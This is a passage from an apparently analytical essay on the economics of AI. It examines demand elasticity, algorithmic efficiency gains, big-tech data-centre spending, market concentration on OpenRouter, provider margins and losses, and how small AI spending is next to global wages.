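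The evidence from new models is also mixed. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model but not among the most capable, seemed to add to total use without taking much from rivals. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds that some very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

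These studies mostly measure how buyers respond within days or weeks. A business may need a year to redesign its work around cheaper AI, so the long-run elasticity could be much larger, but nobody has a good estimate of it. If the long-run elasticity were also close to 1.1, and costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production, AI's growth would accelerate only if AI created a lot of its own demand (Byrnes's feedback, g in the earlier illustration, would have to be above about 0.64).

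### Better methods and more chips

Supply can grow because companies build more chips or because they learn to do more with the chips they have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the second effect for training. It places models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on many benchmarks, and assumes that

ability = k × log(training computation) + b

where b measures the quality of the training methods. To find k, it compares small and large models from the same family, which share the same methods. The average for three families is 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

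The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. Results differ widely across the three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which may not be true.

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in ability, although computing was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that "most" allows for larger models, possibly including the company's best ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credited better algorithms for much of the recent improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*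 (2026).

These gains weaken the argument that scarce chips and electricity would slow the expansion of AI, because a company that finds a better method can increase supply without waiting for a new factory. But a sixfold saving in training doesn't cut the cost of running a model sixfold, and customers pay mostly for running it.

Big technology companies are also spending heavily on hardware. Fortune (2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is more than twice the $325 billion that the four had planned for 2025. Much of this spending adds to demand first, because companies have to buy chips, memory and turbines before they can sell a data centre's services.

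### Which side of the race is ahead?

At any fixed level of AI ability, supply has grown faster than demand. The price fell by 71 percent a year even though demand at a given price increased ninefold each year. In the market for computing power, however, demand grew faster than supply between October 2025 and March 2026, because the companies that make chips and power equipment could not expand as quickly as developers could find better ways to use the chips.

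New leading models have often cost about the same per token as the ones they succeeded. An AI that matched an able human worker would at first be a leading model, so if this pattern continued, it might cost about as much per token as earlier leading models when it was released, even though the same ability would cost much less a year later. But the price per token is an incomplete measure of the cost of replacing a worker, because a long task can take millions of tokens and better models may need more or fewer of them.

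If we treat the growth of OpenRouter as growth in production, the price of a fixed level of ability fell by about 21 percent each time production doubled. This is close to the experience curve for solar panels. But because output grew at a fairly steady rate, the data would fit just as well if costs fell with time regardless of how much was produced. Algorithmic research might have lowered the price even if sales had grown much more slowly.

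### How much power do AI companies have over prices?

The market has few large sellers. In a typical week, ten models account for 88 percent of customer spending on OpenRouter. In early 2026, only three developers each had more than 5 percent of that revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that for most kinds of use, the market was about as concentrated as one with two or three firms of equal size. On Microsoft's Azure service, more than half of business customers used just one model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90 percent of their use.

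Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in the first year. About four fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from rivals. They estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another processes about 15 times as many tokens at the same price, while a 10 percent price cut increases a model's tokens by only about 7 percent. Companies therefore compete mainly by releasing better models.

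Cheaper alternatives limit prices less than one might expect. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter also rose, from 27 in late 2024 to 90 a year later. Yet open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of tokens in December 2025, down from 45 percent in August. Buyers may distrust these models, or the tests may not measure real differences in quality.

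Competition keeps prices much closer to costs when many firms offer the same model. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that hosts of Meta's Llama 3 charged less than twice what they would have paid to rent the chips. Closed models have larger margins. The median gross margin in Zhang and colleagues' data was 73 percent, so running the model cost 27 cents per dollar of revenue. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, which makes it easier for sellers to charge different prices for different levels of quality.

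### Do prices cover costs?

Prices easily cover the cost of running many models, but not the cost of keeping up with competitors. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Its revenue had almost tripled in a year. If revenue doubled while costs stayed the same, OpenAI would nearly break even, but its costs have been rising too.

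A company can have a high gross margin and still make a large loss, mainly because of the cost of research. A model has to earn back the cost of its training before customers leave for a better one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if running a model costs 40 percent of revenue, its annualized revenue about a month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost. A model that cost $500 million to train would need annualized revenue of at least $1.3 billion by then. The company can reuse some of the methods, data and equipment for its next model, so the first one does not have to repay the whole investment.

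How profitable OpenAI and Anthropic look depends on how quickly accountants assume the companies' models lose value. In 2025, each company's revenue minus the cost of running its models was less than the value lost by the models and methods it had built. If those assets had lost value as slowly as official statistics assume for software, both companies would have shown a surplus. OpenAI's result also depends on whether one includes the cost of serving free users.

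A company could not escape these losses just by stopping research. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a leading developer that released nothing new would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year. Today's prices therefore depend on investors who expect much higher revenue later. If those investors lost patience, companies might raise prices, spend less on research or merge. Prices could then rise even if the cost of running a model kept falling.

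If $740 billion of data-centre buildings and equipment lasted five years on average, it would lose $148 billion of value a year, before counting electricity or staff. That is more than Azhar's estimate of what customers outside China spent on generative AI in a year. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also use their equipment for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. But it shows that they are building for a much larger market than the present one.

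### A market for AI that does little of the world's work

The $110 billion that customers spent on generative AI is about 0.2 percent of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn worldwide. Successful new products often grow fast from such a small base, so this growth does not show that demand would keep growing if AI could do most jobs. OpenRouter's customers also differ from the customers that such an AI would need. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens whose use OpenRouter has classified, and nobody knows whether hospitals or building firms would respond to lower prices as software developers do.

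The data are even less informative about whether AI creates demand for more AI. By 2026, the largest applications on OpenRouter were mostly AI agents, which may call a model dozens of times to carry out one request. A person or a human-run company still decides what the agent should do and pays the bill, so this is only a little like machines buying from machines.
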